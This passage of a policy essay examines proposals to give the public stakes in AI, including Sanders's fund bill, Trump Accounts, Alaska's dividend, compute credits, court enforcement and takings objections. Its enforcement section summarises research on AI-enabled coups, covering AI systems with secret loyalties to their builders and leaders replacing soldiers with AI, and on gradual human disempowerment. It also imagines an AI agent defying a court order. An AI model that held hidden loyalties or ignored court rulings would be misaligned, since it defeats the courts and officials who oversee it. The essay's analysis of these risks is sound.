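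The payout is also much less certain than the announcement suggests. Under the bill, 5 per cent of the fund's value is only "authorized to be appropriated" each year, so Congress would still have to approve the money and could approve less. It could also spend the money on something other than cheques. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) mentions housing among the intended uses.

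It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares, so the money would come mainly from company dividends, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making. If the companies paid dividends of 1 per cent of their value, close to the recent average for large American companies, each resident would get about $200. If share prices fell, the fund would shrink, and so would the payments. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, which is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

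A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so reduced profit. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block almost any proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one alone. This holding would give the public more control over developers than any other discussed so far.

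The same arrangement would give seven commissioners influence over every large American AI company at once. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, but one party often holds all three offices, and its leaders could fill the remaining seats with sympathetic independents. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the Supreme Court has narrowed several similar protections since 2020. TAG24 notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, may own no more than 10 per cent of any listed company.

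Under Sanders's safeguards, the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. The ban on coordination would prevent the commission from fixing prices. It might also prevent the commission from slowing down all developers together, although Sanders said in his announcement that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Making only one company pause would let its competitors get ahead.

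The bill would also give companies such as Google 90 days to separate their AI business from their other operations. AT&T needed two years to break itself up in the 1980s. According to TAG24, the bill has virtually no chance of passing. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's and Trump's ideas for a public stake

AI companies have also proposed public stakes in AI. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes OpenAI's call for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and says that Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Altman met Sanders in early June. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Altman supported public equity but not a 50 per cent stake. Sanders's staff defended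 that figure because it would give the public power over decisions. A smaller stake could still pay dividends but would leave control with those who already have it.

Reports emerged in July that OpenAI had discussed offering the government 5 per cent of the company, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has since been seeking, that stake would be worth about $206 per American. Paying out 4 per cent of this each year would give each person about $8, enough for 12 days of a $20 monthly subscription.

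President Donald Trump spoke on 5 June of a "partnership with the American public" in which people would benefit from the success of AI. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for this at the time. Trump's advisers disagreed about the form. According to TAG24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put shares in children's accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund. Trump later told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. He has published no terms for the partnership.

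The US government already owns shares in many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive in August 2025 and, days later, announced that the government would take about a tenth of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion for the shares, whose value rose as high as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

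The US government's Intel stake is worth about $120 per American, but no American can claim any of it. A state that owns shares but owes nobody a payment gains power over the company without making its residents more independent. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, also objects that a government with a "personal stake in the teams" cannot be a neutral referee. A fund that never voted its shares would have the same problem. If the state paid a dividend that depended on AI profits, a minister who wanted a strict safety rule would have to explain to voters why their cheques were getting smaller. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would weaken the incentive to avoid such rules, but it would also protect people less if AI companies took over other companies' business.

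### SpaceX shares for American children

Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, come closer to Meade's original idea. They are investment accounts for American children, who cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 once the child's parents claim it. The money normally goes into funds that track the American stock market, so the children already own small pieces of most listed AI companies.

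In October 2026 Elon Musk promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, which owns xAI. Press reports valued the gift at up to $10 billion, or about $143 for each of 70 million accounts. A month later he doubled the gift. SpaceX will give one newly issued share to each active account, and Musk will add one of his own (Lin 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*). At the closing price on 25 November, the two shares were worth about $255. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, subject to approvals, and Musk will transfer his in June 2027, when he is free to sell or give away his stock. He has since promised another share every year, without saying how this would work.

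Once a share is in a child's account, neither SpaceX nor the government can easily take it back. Such gifts are also much harder for officials or donors to use as a reward for loyalty. *Trump Accounts explained*, in the Financial Express, reports that a donor must choose a group of at least 5,000 children, for example by age or location, and cannot pick individuals. However, parents cannot refuse the shares, even if they object to the company. SpaceX has not said whether accounts that parents have yet to claim count as active. If they don't, many children could be excluded, since the Treasury opened about 60 million of the 70 million accounts automatically. Britain gave similar accounts to children born between 2002 and 2011, and by 2024 hundreds of thousands of them had reached adulthood without claiming their money.

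The gift does little to spread control over SpaceX. The donated shares carry one vote each, while the shares held mainly by Musk and other insiders carry ten. If all 70 million accounts received both shares, the children would have about 0.2 per cent of the votes between them. Lin reports that Musk controls roughly 82 per cent. (Sanders's bill would cut a founder with 82 per cent to 41, because the fund would receive half of the ten-vote shares too.)

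Holding one company's shares is also a risky way to save. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, announced in July that she would give shares to more than 2 million children. A share was then worth $165, according to *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026). By 25 November it had fallen 23 per cent. Families generally have to keep donated shares for five years, or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17 if that comes sooner, so they cannot swap them for a safer fund before then.

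Meade and Rawls would probably have liked the accounts better than how they are funded. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account* reports that families and friends can add up to $5,000 a year. If the investments grow by 5 per cent a year, a child who receives only the government's $1,000 will have about $2,400 at 18, while a child whose parents also add $5,000 every year will have more than $140,000. Without the inheritance taxes that Meade wanted, universal accounts can leave ownership about as unequal as before.

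Donors also have their own reasons for giving. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, plans a gift to the accounts too, which Reuters described as the latest sign that the company wants better relations with the Trump administration. Children benefit whatever the motive, but their next share depends on a donor still finding it worthwhile to please the government, or on Musk keeping his promise.

### Alaska's dividend

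A fund with a legal duty to pay seems much safer than a billionaire's promise. Alaska's Permanent Fund is the best-known example. In 1976 the state's voters amended its constitution to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the fund, and since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend. For more than thirty years, the state calculated the amount with a formula written into law.

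In 2016, after a collapse in the oil price caused a large state budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Alaskans received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), holding that the constitution did not exempt the dividend from the ordinary budget process, so the legislature has to appropriate the money each year and the governor may veto it. The formula remained in the statute, but it did not entitle anyone to a payment.

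The dividend has varied widely since then, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund holds more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan. The constitution protects the fund's principal, which politicians can invest but not spend. The wealth is therefore very secure, but politicians negotiate residents' income from it each year. Cutting the dividend loses politicians support because it is popular, and Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising to restore it in full. He then found that large dividends required deep cuts to the university and other services.

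Sanders's fund would have the same weakness, because its payout would also depend on a yearly vote. A constitutional amendment could set a minimum payment, but it would be very hard to pass and equally hard to change if the companies stopped making money. Shares in a person's own name don't depend on a yearly vote, but their owner can sell them once the restrictions end.

### Who ended up with the vouchers

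Russia gave away much of its industry in this way after the Soviet Union collapsed. From October 1992 every Russian could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in a company, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Many sold because prices were rising very fast, wages often arrived late, and few people could judge whether a particular factory was worth anything. A voucher usually sold for between $4 and $20.

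The largest blocks of shares went to company insiders. Most large enterprises chose a scheme that let managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the votes on easy terms, and by 1994 insiders held about two-thirds of the average privatised company. Managers then bought shares from their workers or pressed them not to sell to outsiders. Workers who depended on the factory for their flats and their children's nursery could hardly refuse. Outside shareholders could not rely on the law to protect them. In 1994 the aluminium smelter at Krasnoyarsk deleted a London trading firm's stake from its share register.

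Some of Russia's richest men bought vouchers in bulk, but they got their most valuable holdings by lending to the government. In 1995 and 1996 the government pledged its remaining shares in several oil and metals companies to a few bankers in return for loans, which it never repaid. The bankers took the shares at auctions they had largely arranged themselves. Officials and insiders could therefore have concentrated ownership of much of Russian industry even if no ordinary citizen had sold a voucher.

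Czechoslovakia did not let people sell their vouchers. From 1992 adults could buy a voucher book of investment points for about a week's average wage, then either bid for shares themselves or hand the points to a fund. The financier Viktor Kožený promised investors in his Harvard funds (which had no connection with the university) ten times the price of the book after a year and a day. Hundreds of other funds also made offers, and in the first round people gave funds more than 70 per cent of all points.

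Most Czechs still owned something, but fund managers controlled the companies. Banks in which the state kept large stakes ran many of the biggest funds and also lent to the companies those funds owned. Managers could sell a factory's equipment cheaply to their own firm and leave the shareholders with the debts. Czechs called this "tunnelling". Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him of fraud in his absence.

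A ban on selling vouchers therefore does not keep power widely spread if people can sign over their votes. American investors have better protection against theft, with independent share registers, published accounts and courts that hear their complaints. But control can also become concentrated lawfully, for example if 70 million young shareholders let the few firms that run index funds cast their votes.

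### Shares that Alaska Natives cannot sell

Alaska's Native peoples have owned shares for more than fifty years under much stricter rules. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by giving about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new Native-owned corporations. Native people alive at the time typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also got shares in a village corporation. They could leave the shares to their heirs but could not sell them for twenty years.

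As 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, the land on which people hunted and fished. In 1988 Congress extended the ban on selling shares indefinitely, unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. No regional corporation's shareholders have done so. Judged by how long they have lasted, these holdings are among the most successful on record. The settlement also reduced the role of luck by requiring each regional corporation to share 70 per cent of its revenue from timber and minerals on its land with the others.

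This arrangement has disadvantages for the owners. A shareholder who needs money for an operation cannot sell her shares or borrow against them. If managers run the corporation badly, she can vote against them at the next election, but she cannot leave by selling. She also has difficulty telling how badly they have done, because the shares have no market price. Children born after 1971 received no shares unless a relative gave or left them some. The 1988 law allowed corporations to issue new shares to younger people, and several have done so, but each time the existing shareholders had to vote to reduce their own stakes.

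### What a ban on selling costs

The same choice would arise with shares in AI companies. Suppose everyone received $20,600 worth and could sell at any time. If 5 per cent of the remaining owners sold all their shares each year and never bought any back, about 36 per cent of people would still have theirs after twenty years. The sellers would mostly be the people with the least savings, for whom independence mattered most.

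Suppose nobody could sell, and the translator needed $6,000 for urgent dental work. Although she would own shares worth $20,600 on paper, she might have to borrow the money at 25 per cent interest. That would cost her $1,500 in the first year, nearly twice the $820 that the shares might pay. Restrictions on selling also make a share worth less to its owner. American investors have often demanded discounts of 20 to 35 per cent when buying shares that they could not freely resell.

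A time limit is the mildest restriction. It stops people from selling in the first months, when they know least about what they own, and the five-year rule for donated shares in Trump Accounts may help in this way. But a limit only delays sales. Starting in 1887, the US government divided many Native American reservations into family plots that the owners could not sell for 25 years. Officials often lifted the restriction early. By 1934 the owners had lost about 27 million acres, roughly two-thirds of what they had received. Many lost their land because they needed cash or could not pay the taxes they owed once the restrictions ended. Alaska's Native shareholders avoided similar losses because Congress renewed the ban on selling their shares before it expired.

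A cap limits how much one buyer can accumulate. Iceland lets fishing companies trade their rights to catch fish, but no company may hold more than 12 per cent of the total. This prevents a monopoly but does not keep small boats in business, since nine companies could own all the rights without breaking the rule. Enforcing a cap also requires finding out who really controls each buyer. For shares in AI companies, a cap on votes would be more useful than a cap on ownership, because a pension fund with a large stake does less harm than a founder with a small stake and most of the votes.

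If an allowance expires and is renewed every year, people can't lose it permanently by selling or wasting it. Since 2017 Seattle has given residents four $25 vouchers in each local election season, which they can give to candidates but may not sell. Residents who waste their vouchers get new ones next season, and newcomers receive them too. However, fewer than one resident in ten uses them, and the city council or the voters could end the programme. A yearly allowance therefore removes the risk that people will sell their holding, but the government can still reduce or end it, as Alaska's governor did when he cut the state's oil dividend in 2016.

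The law could also allow people to sell their shares, but only to a public fund, at the market price. The translator could then pay her dentist, and the fund could give her shares to a child born that year. People could cover most emergencies this way, and no one could buy up a controlling stake. The translator would still end up with no shares, and the fund would need enough cash to buy from many people at once during a recession, when share prices are low. But of the possible restrictions, this one seems to involve the smallest trade-off.

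### Reselling compute credits

Altman's version of universal basic compute would let people sell their part. The effect on them would depend heavily on whether they could sell only one year's processing or the right to all future years. The translator's equal share of Colossus 2, 12 hours a year on a modern chip, would sell for about $49. If she sold this year's hours to a drug company, she would still get another 12 hours next January. If she could sell the right itself, a dealer might offer her a few hundred dollars, and she would then have no compute for the rest of her life.

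Around Valencia in eastern Spain, each farm has a right to a turn at the irrigation water, which the farmer cannot sell separately from the land. In nearby Elche, people could own water without owning land, so many farmers had to buy theirs at auction from owners who didn't farm. A law on compute could follow Valencia by barring people from selling their permanent right, but still let them trade each year's hours so that chips don't sit idle when the holders don't need them.

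Yearly sales would still let one company buy most of the processing. It could pay all 340 million Americans $49 each for their hours and have the whole of Colossus 2 for a year. This would cost about $17 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's reported annual revenue. For the credits to limit concentration, legislators would have to cap the amount that any one developer could use, including through subsidiaries and partners.

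People would probably find ways around a total ban on selling their compute allotments. Some American shopkeepers illegally buy food stamps for cash, often at about half their value, and compute would be easier to pass on because nothing physical changes hands. A translator, for example, could run a stranger's job under her own name and receive a payment for "consulting". It would be simpler to let her sell most of her hours openly and reserve a small part that only she can use, so that she still has some compute even if she sells the rest.

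## Enforcement, and the property of the powerful

A law that reserves some computing time for the translator helps her only if someone makes the issuer honour it. Her data rights, her shares and even her copy of a model depend on enforcement too. Owners in a well-run country rarely think about this, because they seldom have to sue anyone or call the police. But a right against a large company or a ministry is worth little unless courts are willing to rule against it and officials to carry out the ruling.

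### Why states protect ordinary people

Several writers on AI argue that this willingness depends on conditions that AI could remove. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A right protects its holder only if someone powerful enough enforces it.
2. Governments have enforced ordinary people's rights partly because they needed those people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI may come to do most of the work, AI companies may pay most of the taxes, and machines may carry out orders that now require people.
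4. Governments will then have less reason to enforce ordinary people's rights.

If the argument is right, holdings in AI would become insecure just when people had little else to live on.

The claim about what governments need is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is a side effect of being needed, because an economy that runs on human labour has to keep its workers alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century. Income and payroll taxes, much of them on wages, bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the effect of being needed because no society has ever been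 without it.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the future they fear to countries that live on oil. A ruler whose money comes from oil can neglect schools and roads without going broke. Drago and Laine argue that if AI could do most or all human work, governments and companies could neglect everyone in the same way.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that they found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry and started to receive most of the profits. Norway stayed democratic with a great deal of oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. Drago himself told the Limitless Podcast that the powerful will not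 necessarily stop caring about people when they lose the incentive to care.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to administer, and that these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader could do without soldiers by using AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, designing weapons and breaking into computers. The systems might also have secret loyalties to whoever built them, or a few officials might have sole access to the most capable ones.

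*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the US economy, so if people lose their wages, AI companies lose many of their customers and may struggle to pay for new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that eventually serves mainly AI operations, but they don't show that it could get there without a crash, which would give voters time to react.

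Governments also look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. Pensioners vote, and most workers have parents they want looked after. This is some reason for optimism, although no country has yet had a population made up almost entirely of people whose labour it didn't need.

People could lose much of their bargaining power if AI does most of their work. As a rough illustration, suppose the US government cancels a yearly payment of $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, saving $340 billion a year, and a tenth of the workforce goes on strike. The US economy produces about $82 billion a day. If the strike stops a tenth of that, the lost output will equal a year's savings after about 41 days. If AI did nine-tenths of the strikers' current work, they would have to strike for more than a year to cause the same loss. The government would bear only part of the loss,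 through lower tax revenue. A real strike would therefore work mainly by alarming voters and employers, and it would not alarm employers much if they no longer needed the strikers.

### Holders who defend what they have

The best reply to this argument is that people can secure rights now, while governments still need them, and defend those rights together later. Social Security is the most encouraging precedent. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) argues that the programme helped make older Americans the country's most politically active age group by giving them an income, time, and a shared interest in protecting both. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed diverting part of the payroll tax into private accounts, and resistance was so strong that Congress never voted on the plan. The families who lost their entitlement to welfare in 1996 were poorer, fewer and much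 less organised than Social Security's defenders.

A payment to every resident should therefore be easier to defend than a benefit for a small group. It also helps if people notice a cut immediately and know whom to blame. A government that cut everyone's $1,000 to $500 would face an outcry, but if it let the public data centre's chips grow old and slow, the translator might just think her software had got worse.

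This defence also assumes that elections still decide who governs. Pensioners protected Social Security by threatening to vote politicians out, which would not work against a leader who could ignore election results. Early rights would probably be enough if AI took over work gradually in a country with strong courts and competitive elections, roughly the conditions under which Norway dealt with oil. They would do little against the sudden seizure of power that Davidson and colleagues describe.

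Receiving income from AI also doesn't guarantee that people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In their more extreme scenario, AI operations also outbid people for land and energy, so the translator could be unable to pay her rent even if she received all the money the law promised her.

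### A ruling that the government ignores

Suppose Congress has given every resident 12 hours a year on a modern chip, in a data centre run by a federal agency. A translator uses some of her hours to translate documents for families who are suing the immigration service. The agency cancels her allotment for "misuse", and she sues. A federal judge finds no evidence of misuse and orders the agency to restore her access within seven days, but the agency does not comply.

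A judge can hold officials who disobey a court order in contempt, which in principle means fines or jail. But the marshals who would arrest them work for the Department of Justice, which answers to the president. In a 2018 study of federal agencies that disobeyed court orders, the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo found that higher courts almost always blocked fines and imprisonment. Agencies usually complied anyway, because officials and their lawyers regarded a finding of contempt as a disgrace.

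In two American cases, whether a court ruling against a state was enforced depended on whether the president chose to act. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, and that the state had wrongly imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived there without a state licence. Georgia kept him in prison for another ten months. The federal government did not protect the Cherokee's land, and in 1838 its soldiers drove them off it. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock school that a court had ruled they could attend. President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort them in.

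The translator's best hope is therefore the people inside the agency. A government lawyer who lies to the judge may lose her licence. An engineer who knows about the ruling may reopen the account, or tell a newspaper why it is still closed. If an AI agent manages the accounts and drafts the court filings, the minister needs neither the lawyer nor the engineer, and shame will not deter the agent from defying the court.

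Congress could make the ruling harder to ignore by changing who has to act. It could have three independent operators run the machines, each holding a full copy of the register, and require them to reopen an account when they receive an order signed with the court's own digital key. The agency could no longer block the order by doing nothing. It would have to stop all three operators, perhaps by sending armed officers to their buildings, and the public would notice. Davidson and colleagues make related proposals for government in general, such as buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers and giving more than one institution access to the most capable models. A court with its own AI could at least check whether the agency's explanation was true.

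None of this would stop an executive that could break into all three operators' systems or was willing to use force. A computer at home protects the translator somewhat better, since she doesn't need anyone to switch it back on. The agency would have to send someone to her home to take it, and would have to do the same for each person if it wanted to take computers from a million people like her.

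### New York's taxi medallions

People who defend their own rights often defend them against newcomers too. New York's taxi medallions were the kind of government-issued holding that interested Reich, and their owners were well organised. When the city capped the number of cabs in 1937, a medallion cost $10. In 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million, and there were only about 13,000, a number that had barely changed in decades.

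Early owners, or their heirs, became rich. A driver who came later either borrowed heavily to buy a medallion or rented a cab from an owner, often for more than $100 per 12-hour shift. The system also hurt passengers. The city found that yellow cabs picked up about 95 per cent of their passengers in the busiest parts of Manhattan or at the airports, so people in Queens or the Bronx could rarely hail one. When the state authorised up to 18,000 green cabs to serve those areas, medallion owners sued and delayed the plan for about a year, until New York's highest court ruled against them in 2013.

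Uber and Lyft then got around the cap, because the law treated their cars as pre-booked services that needed no medallion. By 2018 the city had more than 80,000 ride-hailing cars, and medallions were selling for less than $200,000. Drivers who had bought near the top with loans they could never repay suffered most, and many of them were immigrants. The city had advertised medallions as a sound investment and earned hundreds of millions of dollars from selling new ones. In 2021, after drivers went on a hunger strike, the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans, which cut many debts from more than $500,000 to $170,000.

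A taxi medallion made its owner independent of an employer, but most of its price came from the city's promise to keep competitors out, and it lost most of its value when that promise failed. The value of compute rights could also depend on excluding others if a government gave today's residents permanent, saleable shares of a fixed amount of capacity. The owners would have a reason to oppose every new data centre, and anyone born later would have to rent from them. Rights that people receive by living in a place, and that grow with total capacity, avoid both problems.

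### How property helps platforms grow

Most medallion owners who drove their own cabs were small proprietors. Property law protects Google and Amazon just as firmly. Guggenberger (2026) argues in *The Platform-Property Paradox* that property law is a main reason such companies became so large.

Lawyers and economists usually credit property with three benefits. An owner bears the consequences of how he uses his property, so a farmer who overgrazes his own field suffers the loss himself (economists call this internalising externalities). Property also divides the world into parts that people can manage separately, so a woman can mend her roof without consulting her neighbours. Guggenberger calls this modularity. Finally, property supports liberty by keeping others from interfering with the owner. In the older tradition that includes Harrington, it also frees him from living at someone else's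 mercy, even if that person never harms him.

Guggenberger's paradox is that on digital networks the first of these benefits destroys the other two. A network becomes more useful to each member as more people join. Nobody owns email, so its users share that gain. Facebook, however, decides who may connect to its network and on what terms, so it can keep much of the gain. Its size then makes it hard to leave or compete with. A few companies end up with most of the market, and their customers depend on them. When Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025, millions of people lost access to applications run by companies that had no other connection to Amazon.

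Guggenberger argues that several bodies of law together protect platforms' control of their networks. Contract law lets a platform bind anyone who clicks "I agree", and sometimes people who merely keep using the site. According to a US Federal Trade Commission complaint, Facebook required outside developers who used its data connections to promise not to compete with its core services. Patents and trade secrets protect the technology. Alphabet, Google's parent company, received 2,698 US patents in 2024, and American patent law has no equivalent of copyright's fair use. Section 230, a federal statute, also shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so they can profit from organising that material without paying for much of the harm it does.

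Anti-hacking law helps keep competitors out. The start-up hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn to analyse the job market, and LinkedIn tried to stop it. A federal appeals court sided with hiQ in 2019, but the Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider. The case ended in 2022 with a settlement that barred hiQ from copying profiles in breach of LinkedIn's terms.

Privacy law is the most awkward example for anyone who wants people to own their data. It gives the translator a right to keep companies from accessing her records. When she consents to a platform's terms, that platform gains access but its competitors do not. The platform can then refuse to share her records with them, citing her privacy. Across millions of people, these individual rights can shield the company that collected the consents from competition.

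Guggenberger concludes that the law should cut back exclusive rights over networks, enlarge the digital commons and adjust the protections that remain. This is persuasive for social networks and app stores but less so for AI, because the translator's subscription does not become much more useful when her neighbour buys one, except to the extent that the provider learns from both. Chips are scarce because they are expensive to make, and weaker property rights would not produce more of them. Exclusive rights also gave authors their leverage over Anthropic.

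A sensible reading is that lawmakers should weaken particular rights held by particular companies. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models. A legislature could void such clauses. Small developers would then find it easier to catch up, though OpenAI would earn less from each new model and might invest less in the next. The change would not take away anything the translator owns.

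### Company secrets as property

Large holders can also use property rights against regulators. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. It claimed that the description would reveal trade secrets, so the state would be taking its property without paying. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such a general description would put any trade secret at risk. xAI appealed the decision.

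Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more such cases. Copyright probably does not cover a model's weights, because a mathematical process produces them, so developers rely heavily on secrecy. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as private property under the Takings Clause. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value, and a rule that destroys all of a property's value is the easiest kind to challenge. Musser advises legislators not to promise companies that their submissions will stay secret, and to let companies claim compensation through arbitration, so that a court need not strike down the entire law.

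Super wanted courts to use the same clause to protect subsistence benefits, but they have not done so. xAI can at least argue in court that a description of its data is its property, while a customer whose account xAI closes would have great difficulty arguing the same about her access.

### The takings objection to a public stake

The Takings Clause is an even bigger obstacle to Senator Sanders's plan to give a public fund half the stock of large AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that stock is private property, so the government would have to pay for it. Taking only half would not change this, just as a government that seized half of someone's house would still owe him for it. The Supreme Court has even found a taking where New York made a landlord accept a cable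 company's equipment on her roof. Sanders calls his measure a tax, but Somin replies that if the name were enough to exempt it from the Takings Clause, the government could take over any house or charity by calling the seizure a tax payable in control rights.

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose earlier article inspired the bill, defend the measure as a real tax that happens to be payable in shares. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on. The case shows that a tax need not be in cash. But Maryland took a tenth of the packers' empty shells, which gave it no say in how the packers ran their businesses. Sanders wants half of each company, largely to influence how it is run, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz count that influence among the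 main benefits. The measure looks more like what Somin calls it as their case for public control gets stronger.

Even if the measure is a tax, it may be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires to raise money from each state in proportion to its population. For a tax on AI companies this would be absurd, because Mississippi, with nearly 1 per cent of the country's people and hardly any of its AI wealth, would have to supply nearly 1 per cent of the revenue. In *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered*, Brooks and Gamage argue that courts should read "direct tax" narrowly and "excise", which escapes the requirement, broadly. That would help Sanders. Glogower (2024) would have courts pay less attention to labels and more to factors such as who pays and how severe the burden is. That would probably hurt Sanders, whose measure would take half the equity of a small group of companies.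 No court has ruled on a tax like this one, so a confident prediction either way seems unwise.

Paying compensation would remove the constitutional problem, but it would also remove most of the benefit. If the government borrowed $7 trillion at 4 per cent to buy the shares, it would owe $280 billion a year in interest. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would distribute the same amount, so residents would gain no money unless the shares returned more than 4 per cent a year, though they would still have a say in the companies.

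Somin also rejects the moral case for the plan. Sanders says that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. Somin replies that refrigerators and books do too, and that this does not entitle the state to take half of every publisher. If a developer used stolen work, he says, the victims should sue. This is a fair answer for authors with a registered copyright, but it offers little to a Reddit user who has no such claim. A payment to every resident would not compensate her in proportion to what she wrote, either.

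His practical worry is that politicians would control the companies, and he asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Donald Trump to run the AI industry. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that once the state owns stakes, the remaining fight is over who uses the power and for what. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that privately negotiated stakes are worse. If a president privately negotiates a stake in OpenAI, the next one could privately unwind it, and the public might never learn what the company got in return. They think the order that took Fable 5 offline shows that companies are better off under a statute than under officials' improvised demands.

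The bill's revenue threshold would also discourage companies from growing past it. The owners of a company worth $10 billion would lose $5 billion if its annual AI revenue grew from $199 million to $201 million. Many companies would stay just below the threshold or split in two. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* makes this criticism and adds that the risk of confiscation would distort investment. A tax that rose gradually with company size would reduce the incentive to stay small, but not the distortion of investment.

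Strong property rights against the state protect everyone who owns something, and they protect the largest owners most. The Takings Clause doesn't distinguish between large and small holdings, so a court that let Congress take half of Musk's SpaceX shares as a tax would also weaken the protection of the two shares in a child's Trump Account. Legislators can give small holdings extra protection. Many American states already stop creditors from seizing a family's home up to a certain value, and a tax can exempt the first few thousand dollars of shares.

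### Remedies that hand out no property

Governments have other ways to reduce dependence on large companies, such as breaking them up. A break-up can give a company's customers and competitors more choice. If Google had to sell its cloud business, for instance, a start-up could rent chips from it without paying a rival. But a break-up does not always create competition where people need it. After AT&T was split up in 1984, Americans could choose among long-distance carriers, while most still had only one local phone company. Similarly, separating Google's models from its chips would still leave those chips with one company.

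Antitrust enforcement also gives officials much discretion over whom to sue and when to settle. In 1971 President Richard Nixon was recorded discussing how to use the threat of antitrust suits to get better coverage from the television networks. He thought the threat might be more useful to him than the suits themselves.

Regulation can protect people where there is only one supplier. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) doubts that a tax paid in shares would raise much cash, and thinks control is the better reason for a public stake. He suggests a "golden share", which gives the state special powers over certain decisions, or treating AI companies as public utilities, with officials supervising their prices and services. American reformers once applied the utility idea to warehouses, ice plants and milk.

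A utility rule could give the translator fair prices and a right to service, so she would depend much less on her provider's goodwill and more on the regulator's. In 2025 the US government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel, which gives the president a veto over plant closures and some other decisions. Steelworkers may welcome that, but a similar share in Anthropic could give a president a say in whose requests Claude answers. Published rules that bind both the regulator and the company are much safer than a veto that one person can use without giving reasons.

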